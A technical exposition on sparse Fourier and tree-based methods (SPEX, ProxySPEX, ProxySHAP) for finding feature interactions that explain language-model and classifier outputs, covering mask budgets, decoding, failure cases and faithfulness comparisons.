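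Earlier algorithms from signal processing had costs of this kind. Researchers in that field call the Fourier transform used here the Hadamard or Walsh-Hadamard transform. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) combined small transforms with peeling to recover K coefficients from on the order of K(n − log₂ K) outputs. Li and colleagues note that this algorithm exploits the absence of noise and that it was unclear how to adapt it to noisy outputs.

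Li and colleagues' algorithm, SPRIGHT, has two versions that handle noise differently. The simpler one takes a number of random shifts proportional to n, pairs each with n further shifts that differ from it by one feature, and decides each digit by majority vote. It needs on the order of Kn² outputs. The other takes its shifts from an error-correcting code and needs on the order of Kn outputs. The proof assumes that the nonzero coefficients fall on sets drawn uniformly from all 2ⁿ, that they have equal absolute values, and that the noise is independent and normally distributed. Li and colleagues say they assume equal absolute values only to simplify the analysis, and that the analysis readily extends to any finite list of coefficient values and can be generalized to other distributions of sets.

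SPRIGHT needs at least n shifts because any of the 2ⁿ sets of features might have a large coefficient, and picking out one of them takes n yes-or-no answers. Picking out a set of at most a few features takes far fewer. *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) gave the first algorithm to learn K coefficients on sets of at most d features using on the order of Kd log n outputs. It also gave a version that is robust to noise, with a bound on the squared error that requires no statistical assumptions about the noise.

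Kang and colleagues derived SPEX from SPRIGHT and report that SPRIGHT itself fails on every problem in their paper. They don't say this about the algorithm of Amrollahi and colleagues, whom they credit with an earlier use of random matrices for sparse transforms. The growth rate of Kd log n was already known, so SPEX's contribution is mostly practical: a new source of shifts, a decoder that uses the size of each measurement as well as its sign, and repeated correction of the estimates.

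### Reading a set from check digits

A sender can protect a message from noise by appending check digits, each giving the parity of a subset of the message's digits. The receiver compares the message with the checks to correct a limited number of errors. In a Bose–Chaudhuri–Hocquenghem (BCH) code, the designer chooses the number of correctable errors, t, and uses an algebraic construction to determine the subsets.

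The simplest case, t = 1, needs three check digits for four features. SPEX would measure them with three shifts:

| Shift | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A coefficient on feature 2 alone changes sign under shifts 1 and 3, which gives the pattern 101. Each feature has a different pattern, so three shifts are enough to identify a single feature. But the pair {1,2} gives 011, the same pattern as feature 3, so three shifts can't tell them apart. A single wrong sign can also lead to the wrong feature. Feature 4 should give 111, but an error in the third sign gives 110, the pattern of feature 1.

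In SPEX the "message" is the set itself, written as n digits, and each shift measures one check digit. The message's own digits never arrive. SPEX fills their places with zeros and passes these, together with the measured checks, to the decoder. For a set of three features, the zeros are wrong in three places, and the decoder corrects these as if they were transmission errors. It also has to correct any wrong check digits, so the guarantee that Kang and colleagues prove is

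$$\text{sign errors} + |T| \le t$$

The usual decoder for BCH codes begins with the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, which uses the check digits to construct a polynomial whose roots mark the positions of the errors. Chien search then finds the roots by trying every position. At 1,000 features and t = 5, this takes on the order of 10,000 steps per group, whereas checking every set of five features would involve about 8 trillion candidates.

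The code needs 55 shifts for these 1,000 features. Telling 8 trillion possibilities apart takes at least 43 yes-or-no answers, so the code uses only 12 more shifts than the minimum. The extra shifts let it tolerate some errors on smaller sets.

### Sign errors and soft decoding

A group rarely contains only one nonzero coefficient, so SPEX looks for one that dominates and treats the rest as noise. If the largest coefficient in a group exceeds the sum of the others in absolute value, with each taken as an absolute value before summing, every sign is correct. Otherwise, the others can outweigh it under some shifts and flip the sign, which produces wrong digits.

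The decoding condition makes this more serious for large interactions. The last column of the table gives the probability of meeting the condition if each of 40 signs independently has a 2% chance of being wrong.

| Features in the set | Sign errors allowed at t = 5 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 0 | 45% |

With *hard decoding*, a fifth-order interaction tolerates no errors. Hard decoding converts every ratio to 0 or 1 before decoding, which discards useful information about the ratio's size. A ratio of −1.1 is strong evidence of a change of sign, while a ratio of −0.05 could easily have been positive without the interference.

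SPEX therefore uses *soft decoding*, with a Chase decoder. The decoder treats ratios near zero as doubtful and lists the most likely versions of the check digits, mostly by reversing doubtful ones. It tries them in order of likelihood until one decodes. It can then recover a set of five despite one wrong sign, if that sign is among the doubtful ones. This takes more computing time but no more runs of the model. Kang and colleagues mention faster soft decoders in the literature with comparable performance.

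Soft decoding helps less when the unshifted sum is wrong. Every ratio has that sum as its denominator, so if the smaller coefficients reverse its sign, all the check digits are inverted.

After decoding, SPEX checks the result in two ways. The decoded set must belong to the group that produced it, which a wrong set does about once in 256 cases when b = 8. The measured sums must also match the set's expected sign pattern with a correlation above 0.9. On an ordinary correlation scale, 0.9 means the coefficient is about twice as large as the typical interference and about 2% of the signs are wrong.

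### Message passing

To estimate a coefficient's value, SPEX multiplies each shifted sum by the sign expected for its set and averages the results. That coefficient contributes the same amount to every term, while the others change sign from shift to shift and mostly cancel.

If several groups decode to the same set, SPEX averages their estimates of its coefficient, subtracts the average from every group that contains the set (one per matrix), and tries decoding those groups again. Kang and colleagues describe this as message passing between groups and coefficients. SPEX can revise its estimates in later rounds, whereas the peeling described for SMT subtracts coefficients that are already exact.

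The three-feature example shows why this is useful. SPEX uses only signs when it decodes, so it doesn't reject the collision under M = [1 1 0]. The ratios −3, 3 and 3 match the signs for {1}, the set with the larger of the two coefficients, and SPEX's averaged estimate of that coefficient is 3. The other matrix gives the correct value, 2. SPEX averages the two to 2.5 and subtracts this from both groups, along with the −1 it found for {2,3}. This leaves −0.5 of the coefficient for {1} in each group that contained it. In the next round, both groups decode to {1} with a value of −0.5, so the estimate falls to 2 and nothing remains.

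### How many masks it takes

SPEX uses C(p + 1)2ᵇ masks, where C is the number of matrices, p is the number of shifts, and the added 1 counts the unshifted copy of each batch. For an input of 128 features, the default t = 5 requires p = 40 shifts, so C = 3 and b = 8 give 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 masks. Kang and colleagues list the totals for other input sizes, all with C = 3 and t = 5; the numbers of shifts follow from the formula.

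| Features | Shifts | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 20 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 27 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 37–92 | 35 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 45 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 50 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

From the first row to the last, the number of features grows about a hundredfold, but the number of masks grows only by a factor of 2.7. Increasing b by one doubles the number of masks. Because BCH codes come in fixed lengths, the number of masks rises in steps as features are added, so merging two sentences to go from 974 features to 973 saves 3,840 runs at b = 8.

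The formula counts repeated masks separately. This makes almost no difference for long inputs, but it matters for short ones, since an input of 11 features has only 2,048 possible masks. With the default settings and b = 8, running the model on every mask takes fewer model runs than SPEX for inputs of up to 14 features, and it gives the exact transform.

In most software packages, the user sets a mask budget instead of b. In one example in the shapiq documentation, the user allows 500 masks for eight features and the program uses 384, although only 256 different masks exist. basics-lab's *Spectral Explainer*, a package from the researchers who developed SPEX, includes an example with 1,000 masks and 30 features from a breast cancer dataset. If t stays at 5, that budget limits b to 3, which gives eight groups per matrix. Two of the top five interactions in the printed list involve four features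 each. Because there are so few groups, they need checking on fresh masks before anyone relies on them.

### Choosing b and t

The right value of b depends on how many coefficients matter and how small they are. Li and colleagues prove that peeling with three matrices succeeds with high probability if each matrix has at least 0.4073 groups per nonzero coefficient. This result led Kang and colleagues to use three matrices. It assumes that sets are drawn at random and lone coefficients are identified perfectly, so it gives an ideal upper limit.

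Small coefficients set a second limit because they interfere with the larger ones. If they spread evenly over the groups, each group contains 1/2ᵇ of the variance that SPEX has not yet explained. A coefficient's square must be about 4.2 times this amount for only about 2% of its signs to be wrong.

| b | Groups per matrix | Most coefficients, ideal case | Share of unexplained variance a coefficient needs |
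|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 39 | 26% |
| 6 | 64 | 157 | 6.6% |
| 8 | 256 | 628 | 1.6% |

The threshold in the last column is a rule of thumb. Soft decoding lowers it somewhat, and random measurement noise raises it. It also falls during the search, because each coefficient that SPEX subtracts reduces the interference for the rest. At b = 4, the search can begin only if a few coefficients dominate the function, which may be the case when the answer to a question comes from one or two documents.

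Results for SPEX at small budgets differ. Kang and colleagues found that it often beat linear and second-order surrogates even at b = 4. Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n (1,792 to 7,168 masks for 128 features) and found that SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets.

A practical approach is to start with a small b and increase it. If the existing rows of M and the shifts stay the same, adding a row keeps every mask already used and adds an equal number of new ones. The masks used for b = 6 therefore make up a quarter of those needed for b = 8. If faithfulness on separate random masks stops improving, a larger b is probably not worth the extra computation.

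Raising t requires fewer extra masks than raising b. For 128 features and b = 8, t = 3 takes 24 shifts and 19,200 masks, while t = 10 takes 76 shifts and 59,136 masks. Kang and colleagues recommend a t at least as large as the highest order expected, and fixed it at 5 because most of the interactions they recovered had fewer than five features. A t larger than the size of a set also gives more shifts over which to average the coefficient's value. The software library shapiq also defaults to 5, and according to its documentation, there is typically little value in going higher.

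The documentation also describes t as a soft limit and says that SPEX may extract interactions of any order. This seems to conflict with the paper's decoder, which starts from zeros in place of the message and corrects at most t digits, so it should never return a set of more than t features.

The limit can distort an explanation without lowering R² much. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 only when six documents are all visible. Its 64 Fourier coefficients all have an absolute value of 1/64, and at t = 5 SPEX can find all of them except the one on the full set of six. The surrogate still explains 62/63 of the variance, or about 98%. But converting it to AND interactions gives a six-way coefficient of 0 instead of 1. It also gives six five-way interactions of 0.5 each and a series of smaller ones, none of which exist in the original function. If a surrogate contains many heavily overlapping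 interactions of exactly t features, it makes sense to run the model on every mask of the features involved, with everything else visible.

### Computing time and parallel runs

SPEX chooses all its masks before the first run, so the model runs can be done in parallel on multiple machines. At ten runs a second, one machine takes about 72 minutes to run 43,008 masks. The message passing has to go in rounds, because a subtraction in one round changes which groups decode in the next, but it takes little computation and doesn't involve the model.

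Kang and colleagues give the total computing time, apart from the model's, as

$$O\big(2^b\,(n\,t \log n + n\,b)\big)$$

The first term covers generating the masks and decoding the groups. The second covers checking that each decoded set belongs to its group. If the number of groups is proportional to the number of important coefficients, s, and t is proportional to their highest order, d, the running time becomes O(s·d·n log n). This simplification requires b to be at most about d log n, which holds because there are only about nᵈ sets of up to d features. The paper states this condition for s, but the derivation requires it for log s. Listing all the interactions up to order d takes time at least proportional to nᵈ, so SPEX avoids by far the slowest part of the older methods.

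SPEX still has to run the model tens of thousands of times. Butler and colleagues say this can be prohibitive for large models, and Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the number may be too high for many applications.

### Where SPEX can fail

Nobody has proved that SPEX recovers the important coefficients, and Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work. The condition on sign errors covers the decoding of one group, but doesn't establish how often real groups satisfy it or whether the message passing converges to the right answer. The theorem for SPRIGHT doesn't apply to SPEX, since it relies on different shifts and on coefficients in random locations. Amrollahi and colleagues give a guarantee for low-degree functions, but only for their own algorithm. An analyst therefore has to check each SPEX result by measuring R² on fresh masks.

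SPEX can fail on a very simple function if the function isn't sparse. For example, suppose each word in a 1,000-word text has a separate effect of the same size, with no interactions. A linear regression would recover this function exactly from about a thousand noiseless outputs. SPEX with b = 8 would use 43,008 outputs, and each group would contain about four words on average. By the standard analysis of peeling, the search would stop after finding fewer than a tenth of the effects. With b = 9, SPEX would use 86,016 outputs and, in the ideal case, find all the effects.

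Fitting a linear surrogate and running SPEX on the residual would solve this problem, since subtracting a known function from the recorded outputs requires no new model runs. It would not help with thousands of small pairwise interactions.

SPEX fixes its masks in advance, so it also can't focus on the features that turn out to matter. If the first few thousand outputs show that only 20 of 1,000 sentences affect an answer, the remaining masks still vary all 1,000. Kang and colleagues suggest adaptive masking to reduce the number of runs, though it would give up part of SPEX's parallelism.

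## Cutting the number of model calls with boosted trees

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs partly because it searches for each coefficient separately, even when it has already found related ones. ProxySPEX needs far fewer because it also assumes that the function is hierarchical. Butler and colleagues run the language model on uniformly random masks and train a second model, the *proxy*, which takes much less compute to run, to predict the outputs from the masks. They then compute the proxy's interactions, which takes no further runs of the language model.

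The proxy consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts masks by yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 7 is visible. All masks that reach the same *leaf* of the tree get the same prediction. Boosting fits a small tree to the outputs, subtracts a fraction (the learning rate) of the tree's predictions, and fits the next tree to what remains. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The proxy's prediction for a mask is the sum of the scaled predictions from all the trees.

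Butler and colleagues then calculate the exact Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep only the largest. As an optional last step, they re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs.

Random masks are more convenient than the structured ones that SPEX needs. Analysts can add them in small batches and stop when accuracy on fresh masks levels off. They can also reuse old experiments whose masks were random. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to another group's 300,000 training runs of an image classifier, each on a random half of the training images.

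### Why greedy splits suit hierarchical functions

The fitting algorithm builds each tree greedily. At every point, it chooses the split that most reduces the squared error, without considering what later splits could add. If all 2ⁿ masks are available, a first split on feature i reduces the mean squared error by F({i})². After a first split on feature 1, a further split on feature i reduces the error within each half of the masks by

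$$\big(F(\{i\}) - F(\{1,i\})\big)^2 \ \text{(feature 1 visible)}, \qquad \big(F(\{i\}) + F(\{1,i\})\big)^2 \ \text{(feature 1 hidden)}$$

A pair's coefficient therefore affects the choice of split only after the tree has split on one of the pair's features. In the earlier two-word example, each word has a coefficient of −1/4 and the pair has a coefficient of 3/4. Splitting on word 1 reduces the error by only 1/16, but that is enough to lead the algorithm to the pair's larger effect. Splitting on word 2 then reduces the error by 1 where word 1 is visible and by 1/4 where it is hidden, and the tree fits the function exactly.

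The same holds at higher orders, since a triple's coefficient matters only after the tree has split on two of its features. Butler and colleagues cite a proof that decision trees learn "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous term by a new feature.

With a limited number of masks, a useful split also has to explain more variance than an irrelevant feature would by chance. Given 1,792 masks and 128 features that have no effect, the best-looking feature would still appear to explain about 0.4% of the variance. Each split also divides the masks, so after four splits a branch contains only about 112 of them.

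A random forest uses the same kind of tree but fits each one separately to the full outputs, on a random resample of the data, and averages the predictions. This works badly when the output is a sum of many separate effects. If ten words each have an independent effect, boosting can represent the sum with ten trees of one split each. A single tree needs 1,024 leaves to cover all the combinations, and 1,792 masks provide fewer than two per leaf. In practice, each tree in the forest captures only some of the effects, and averaging then shrinks them.

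Butler and colleagues compared boosted trees with a random forest, a neural network and LASSO on film reviews and on an artificial function. The boosted trees were much more faithful than the others on both. The film reviews are the more informative test because the artificial function was close to an ideal case for the trees. It had random coefficients on ten sets of five features and on all their subsets, which made it perfectly hierarchical.

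### Reading Fourier coefficients from a tree

The Fourier coefficients of a tree follow from those of its branches. A leaf is a constant function, so its only coefficient is on the empty set and equals the leaf's value. For a split on feature i, let F₀ be the coefficients of the branch where i is hidden and F₁ those of the branch where it is visible. Then for each set S in either branch,

$$F(S) = \frac{F_0(S) + F_1(S)}{2}, \qquad F(S \cup \{i\}) = \frac{F_0(S) - F_1(S)}{2}$$

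For example, take a tree for "feature 1 AND feature 2". It splits on feature 1 and predicts 0 if that feature is hidden. Otherwise it splits on feature 2, and predicts 0 if feature 2 is hidden and 1 if it is visible. The lower split comes first in the calculation. Its average is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 and its half-difference is (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2. Combining this branch with the constant 0 gives the coefficients of the whole tree:

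| Set | Feature 1 hidden | Feature 1 visible | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 1/2 | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 |
| {1} | | | (0 − 1/2)/2 = −1/4 |
| {2} | 0 | −1/2 | (0 − 1/2)/2 = −1/4 |
| {1,2} | | | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 |

With both features visible, the parity functions of {1} and {2} are −1 and that of {1,2} is +1, so the prediction is 4 × 1/4 = 1, as it should be. A boosted model's coefficients are the sums of its trees' coefficients.

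A tree of depth d has no interactions above order d, because each prediction depends on at most d features. Its number of coefficients can grow as 4ᵈ, so 5,000 trees of depth 5 could produce up to about five million, although many of these are for the same sets of features and add together.

Butler and colleagues took this extraction algorithm from *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024). Gorji and colleagues credit the recursion to work by Kushilevitz and Mansour in the early 1990s, and use the algorithm to compute SHAP values quickly for models with binary inputs. They find a sparse Fourier representation of the model, which is exact for trees and approximate for neural networks, and calculate the SHAP values from its coefficients. To explain an input, they compare it with a set of background examples. A parity function contributes to the SHAP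 values only when an odd number of its features differ between the input and the background example, and the differing features share the contribution equally.

They tested this on protein and GPU-tuning data with 13 to 236 features. Once the representation was available, their method was 10 to 10,000 times faster than an improved version of KernelSHAP. The speedup comes from reusing one representation for every input. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* uses the same strategy to explain models of DNA repair and of how well guide RNAs work. In both cases the model's inputs have a fixed set of positions. ProxySPEX has to start again for each prompt because it analyses the masks of one text, and a different text has different words in every position.

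### Keeping and refitting the largest coefficients

Butler and colleagues keep the k largest coefficients to make the explanation easier to read. The version of ProxySPEX in shapiq uses the data to determine how many to keep. Leaving out the constant, it keeps the fewest coefficients whose squared values reach 95% of the total, so it discards about 5% of the variance of the trees' predictions.

*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) bounds how much dropping coefficients can change SHAP values, using the sum of the squares dropped. That sum is the squared error averaged over all masks, and the error on the full text can be much larger. If the procedure drops 2,000 small coefficients that account for 5% of the variance, the prediction for one mask could move by up to √(0.05 × 2,000) = 10 standard deviations. A typical shift would be only about 0.2 standard deviations because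 positive and negative terms mostly cancel, but for an AND function every term is positive on the full input, so none cancel. Comparing the final surrogate's prediction for the full text with the model's actual output would show how large the error is there.

Refitting can correct part of this error, along with errors in the trees themselves. It regresses the recorded outputs on the kept parity functions. Butler and colleagues use the refitted values only if they reduce the cross-validation error. To measure that error, they divide the masks into five parts, predict each part with a model fitted to the other four, and average the results. If all the masks were used to choose the sets, the estimate is slightly too optimistic, so the final R² should still be computed on fresh masks. shapiq refits with ridge regression whenever the trees have more than n coefficients.

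### How many runs it takes

Butler and colleagues used αn log₂ n masks, with α = 2, 4, 6 and 8. For 128 features, this is between 1,792 and 7,168, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at its main setting. They took the n log n form from results in compressed sensing, which suggest that the number of measurements should grow with the product of the number of important coefficients and the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to n, and there are about nᵈ candidates, this product is proportional to n log n. They describe this as a heuristic, since those results do not directly apply to trees.

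This budget grows faster with n than SPEX's. At 1,000 features, α = 2 gives about 20,000 masks and α = 8 gives about 80,000, while SPEX uses 43,008. The saving is therefore largest for inputs of moderate length, unless a much smaller α is enough for longer ones. The algorithm accepts any number of masks.

ProxySPEX reportedly matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. This figure comes from two tasks, film reviews scored by DistilBERT and captioned images scored by CLIP, so the reduction could well differ for a large language model's answers.

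The measured gains in total time were smaller, about 3 times for the film reviews and about 5 times for the captioned images. SPEX takes less computation than ProxySPEX for the same number of masks, because ProxySPEX has to tune and fit its trees. Butler and colleagues chose from these settings by cross-validation:

| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Maximum tree depth | 3, 5, no set limit |
| Number of trees | 500, 1,000, 5,000 |
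| Learning rate | 0.01, 0.1 |

Trying every combination on five folds means fitting 90 boosted models. The shapiq code tries eight combinations, with at most 1,000 trees, so it fits 40. If running the language model a tenth as many times makes the whole process five times faster, fitting the trees must take about as long as those runs. The fitting time doesn't depend on the language model's size, so with a model ten times slower, the total speed-up would be about ninefold.

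### When the trees miss an interaction

The trees can find larger sets only when smaller ones have noticeable effects. Butler and colleagues tested the trees on a function they call Synthetic Peak, which is the sum of ten parity functions, each on a random set of five features, with random weights between −1 and 1. No smaller set has any effect in this function, and the trees did poorly.

In this function, no split reduces the error, except by chance, until a branch contains four of the five features in one of the sets. With 100 features, the first four splits in a branch would all use features from a single one of the ten sets about once in 78,000 random attempts. Even then, only about a sixteenth of the masks would remain to estimate the effect. An isolated pair is much less of a problem, because one random split in 50 uses one of its features and thousands of trees provide many chances.

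A more realistic example is a logic puzzle in which each of five statements reverses the correct answer. If the model solves the puzzle, its output depends on whether the number of visible statements is odd or even, so the effect of each statement on its own averages to zero.

This kind of failure usually shows up as a low R² on held-out masks. Trees can fit their training masks closely by memorizing chance patterns, but those patterns don't hold on new masks, so the held-out R² is close to zero or negative. Noisy outputs or too few masks can also cause a low R².

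If neither explains the low R², another option is LASSO on all pairs, which can reuse the recorded outputs. At 128 features, there are only 8,256 non-empty sets to consider. LASSO finds isolated pairs because it tests every pair directly. SPEX is better for isolated higher-order interactions because it doesn't need their subsets, but it needs new outputs for its own structured masks.

A high R² is evidence only that the trees have captured the interactions that account for a good share of the variance. The trees could miss an isolated five-way interaction that accounts for 2% of the variance and still have an R² of 0.98.

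### Computing interactions from the leaves

In their 2026 paper, Thies and colleagues raise two objections to ProxySPEX. The number of Fourier coefficients grows exponentially with tree depth, so ProxySPEX has to discard many of them. Even with all the coefficients, the result describes the trees rather than the model they approximate. Their method, ProxySHAP, addresses both objections. It also starts by fitting boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, but it computes the requested interaction index directly from the leaves.

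Each leaf has a value c, a set V of features that must be visible to reach it, and a set H of features that must be hidden. Its contribution to the tree is c for masks that meet these conditions and 0 for all others. The Möbius coefficients of this function are very simple:

$$M(R) = \begin{cases} c\,(-1)^{|R \cap H|} & \text{if } V \subseteq R \subseteq V \cup H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

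The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices of a set T are both weighted sums of the Möbius coefficients of T and the larger sets that contain it. For a larger set with r features and a set T with t, the weight q(r, t) is 1/(r − t + 1) for the Shapley index and 1/2^(r−t) for the Banzhaf index. Let v and h be the sizes of V and H, and let u be the number of features in T that must be hidden. Collecting the terms of equal size gives the leaf's contribution to the score of T:

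$$c \sum_{i=0}^{h-u} (-1)^{i+u} \binom{h-u}{i}\, q(v+u+i,\ t)$$

A leaf contributes to the score of T only if every feature in T appears on the path to that leaf. The score of T is the sum of these contributions over all leaves of all trees.

In the tree for "feature 1 AND feature 2", only the leaf with both features visible has a nonzero value. That leaf has c = 1, v = 2 and h = 0, so the sum has a single term, q(2, t). Each single feature scores q(2, 1) = 1/2 under either index, and the pair scores q(2, 2) = 1. The Fourier coefficients give the same Banzhaf scores, since −2 × (−1/4) = 1/2 and 4 × 1/4 = 1.

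Thies and colleagues describe their algorithm as polynomial-time, which is true for a given list of interactions. Computing the interactions of every size takes time proportional to the number of leaves times 2ᵈ, where d is the tree's depth. A balanced tree has 2ᵈ leaves, so the bound is 4ᵈ, the same as for the Fourier method. The saving comes from stopping at pairs or triples, and it is very large for deep, lopsided trees. A leaf 30 splits deep can produce about a billion Fourier terms but involves only 435 pairs.

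On nine datasets, the leaf method was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than Fourier extraction, except for triples in trees of depth 3, where the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster. The timings exclude the one-time preparation of the trees. The speedup matters less when the explained model is slow. At one second per run, running the model on 10,000 masks takes almost three hours, so saving a minute on extraction makes little difference.

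### Correcting the proxy's errors

Interaction indices are linear, so the model's index equals the trees' index plus the index of the *residual*, which is the model's outputs minus the trees' predictions. ProxySHAP computes the trees' index exactly and can correct it by adding an estimate of the residual's index, computed with SHAP-IQ's method. With all 2ⁿ masks, the corrected result is exact even if the trees fit badly. RegressionMSR, by Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), had already used this correction for single-feature values.

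The correction adds noise. As with SHAP-IQ itself, the variance for the Shapley index of k ≥ 2 features can grow as n^(k−1)/N, where N is the number of masks. Thies and colleagues measured the effect on 32 tabular datasets:

- For Shapley scores of pairs, the correction helped on inputs of up to 90 features when there were enough masks.
- For Shapley scores of triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 features, even with many masks.
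- For Banzhaf scores of pairs, it stopped helping at about 35 features with 35,000 masks.

The ProxySHAP paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when N is much larger than n^(k−1). ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the trees and estimate the residual. The variance theorem doesn't strictly cover this case because it assumes a function that doesn't depend on the sampled masks. However, using separate masks for the two steps gave worse results.

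For a text of several hundred words, the recommendation is in effect to leave the correction out. ProxySHAP then has the same basic weakness as ProxySPEX, because the interactions it extracts exactly from the trees are only as good as the trees' fit to the model. If the trees miss an isolated five-way interaction, exact extraction can't recover it.

### Speed and accuracy against ProxySPEX

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, usually explaining 30 inputs from each. Where they could compute the true Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, they measured the squared error relative to the true values. ProxySHAP generally had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ did better than ProxySHAP in a few cases, mainly for pairwise interactions among about 30 features when many model calls were allowed.

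Much of the difference comes from truncation. When Thies and colleagues raised the share of squared coefficients that ProxySPEX keeps from 95% towards 100%, its scores moved towards ProxySHAP's. On one dataset with 85 features, a cutoff of 99.9% still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients and brought little improvement. ProxySPEX's truncation limits the average error over random masks, but this benchmark measures individual Shapley interactions, which can depend on many small coefficients. The two methods can therefore differ greatly on this benchmark even if their R² values are close.

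The comparison also leaves out ProxySPEX's own tuning. Thies and colleagues gave both methods trees from the boosting package XGBoost with default settings, so that only the later steps would differ. This is a fair way to compare extraction methods, but it doesn't measure how well ProxySPEX performs as Butler and colleagues ran it.

The largest input, from a chemistry dataset, had 1,776 features, well above the lengths at which Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on text. However, the explained model was itself a set of boosted trees, as it was for all the tabular datasets with more than 25 features. These tests show that the computation is feasible at this size, but not that trees can imitate a language model with 1,776 input words. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that using trees to explain trees may bias the results, and point to tests on other kinds of model, including neural networks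 for images, text and molecules, where ProxySHAP kept its advantage. The text model was DistilBERT on film reviews, and no test used a model that generates answers.

They also tested artificial functions with 70 and 90 features, made by adding AND functions on random sets of up to five or ten features. An AND function has nonzero Fourier coefficients on every subset of its features, so smaller effects could guide the splits, unlike in the Synthetic Peak test.

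For CLIP, the true interactions were unknown, so Thies and colleagues compared explanations by how quickly the model's score changed as they inserted or deleted the features ranked as important. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX at a given budget, and without the correction it took about a tenth of the computing time. The correction didn't improve the results. Thies and colleagues also report that ProxySHAP's R² rose faster at small budgets, but their formula for R² doesn't subtract the mean output, so their values aren't comparable with those Butler and colleagues report.

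### Tuning the trees

The settings of the trees can matter as much as the choice between the two methods. Thies and colleagues tried 200 configurations per problem, selected by an automatic search, and found that many shallow trees tended to work best for large inputs. They turned this into a fixed configuration that needs no search:

| Setting | XGBoost default | Suggested for many features |
|---|---|---|
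| Number of trees | 100 | 2,000 |
| Maximum depth | 6 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on leaf values | 1 | 5 |

With more than 1,000 features, ProxySHAP was more accurate with the suggested configuration than with the default at every budget tested. With fewer features, this advantage shrank as the number of masks grew, and the default eventually did as well or better. The suggested configuration did not improve ProxySPEX on the largest inputs, perhaps because truncation removed the additional small coefficients.

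Shallow trees suit small budgets because each split leaves fewer masks in each branch. But trees of depth 3 can't represent an interaction of more than three features, so it is best to compare them with deeper trees on held-out masks before concluding that higher-order interactions don't matter. shapiq lets the user supply any tree model to ProxySPEX, so the suggested settings are easy to try with both methods.

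### Other ways to save model runs

With some models, an experimenter can reduce the number of calls whatever surrogate is used. CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and compares the two encodings, so an experimenter can encode a few hundred masked images and a few hundred masked captions, then compare every image with every caption. Thies and colleagues describe this as the cross-modal version of FIxLIP, an earlier method for explaining CLIP. For two versions of CLIP, 1,000 calls gave about 26,000 and 279,000 outputs. The outputs share masks, so they contain less information than the same number of independent runs. Separate encoding doesn't work with an ordinary language model, which processes all the words of a prompt together.

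Adaptive masking, which uses earlier outputs to choose each new mask, is more promising for language models. Neither ProxySPEX nor ProxySHAP does this, and Butler and colleagues list adaptive designs as future work. Erginbas and colleagues have developed adaptive Möbius algorithms, but these assume exact outputs.

A simple compromise would be to fit the trees to a first batch of random masks, find the features that appear to have no influence, and keep those visible in a second batch. The second batch could concentrate on combinations of the remaining features, and its texts would stay closer to the original. As before, the risk is missing a feature that matters only through an isolated interaction, because it would appear to have no influence in the first batch and would never be hidden in the second. Also varying a few randomly chosen features from the apparently unimportant ones in the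 second batch would give the trees another chance to find it.

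## Comparing faithfulness with Shapley-type and linear attributions

A list of interactions takes more effort to read than one score per word, so it is worth having only if it predicts the model's output better. Kang and colleagues tested this for SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 DROP questions, grouped by length. DistilBERT scored the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compressed to 8-bit weights and prompted to keep its answers as short as possible, answered the questions. The researchers gave every method the same number of training masks, from 16,128 for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for the longest, and measured R² on 10,000 random test masks per input.

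The table shows the average R² for ten of the 17 groups. The Banzhaf column gives the R² of a linear surrogate they fitted to uniformly random masks with ridge regression. The last column gives the R² of the highest-order Faith-Banzhaf surrogate they could run.

| Input | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Banzhaf (order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 (3) |
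| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 (2) |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 (2) |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −5.29 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 (4) |
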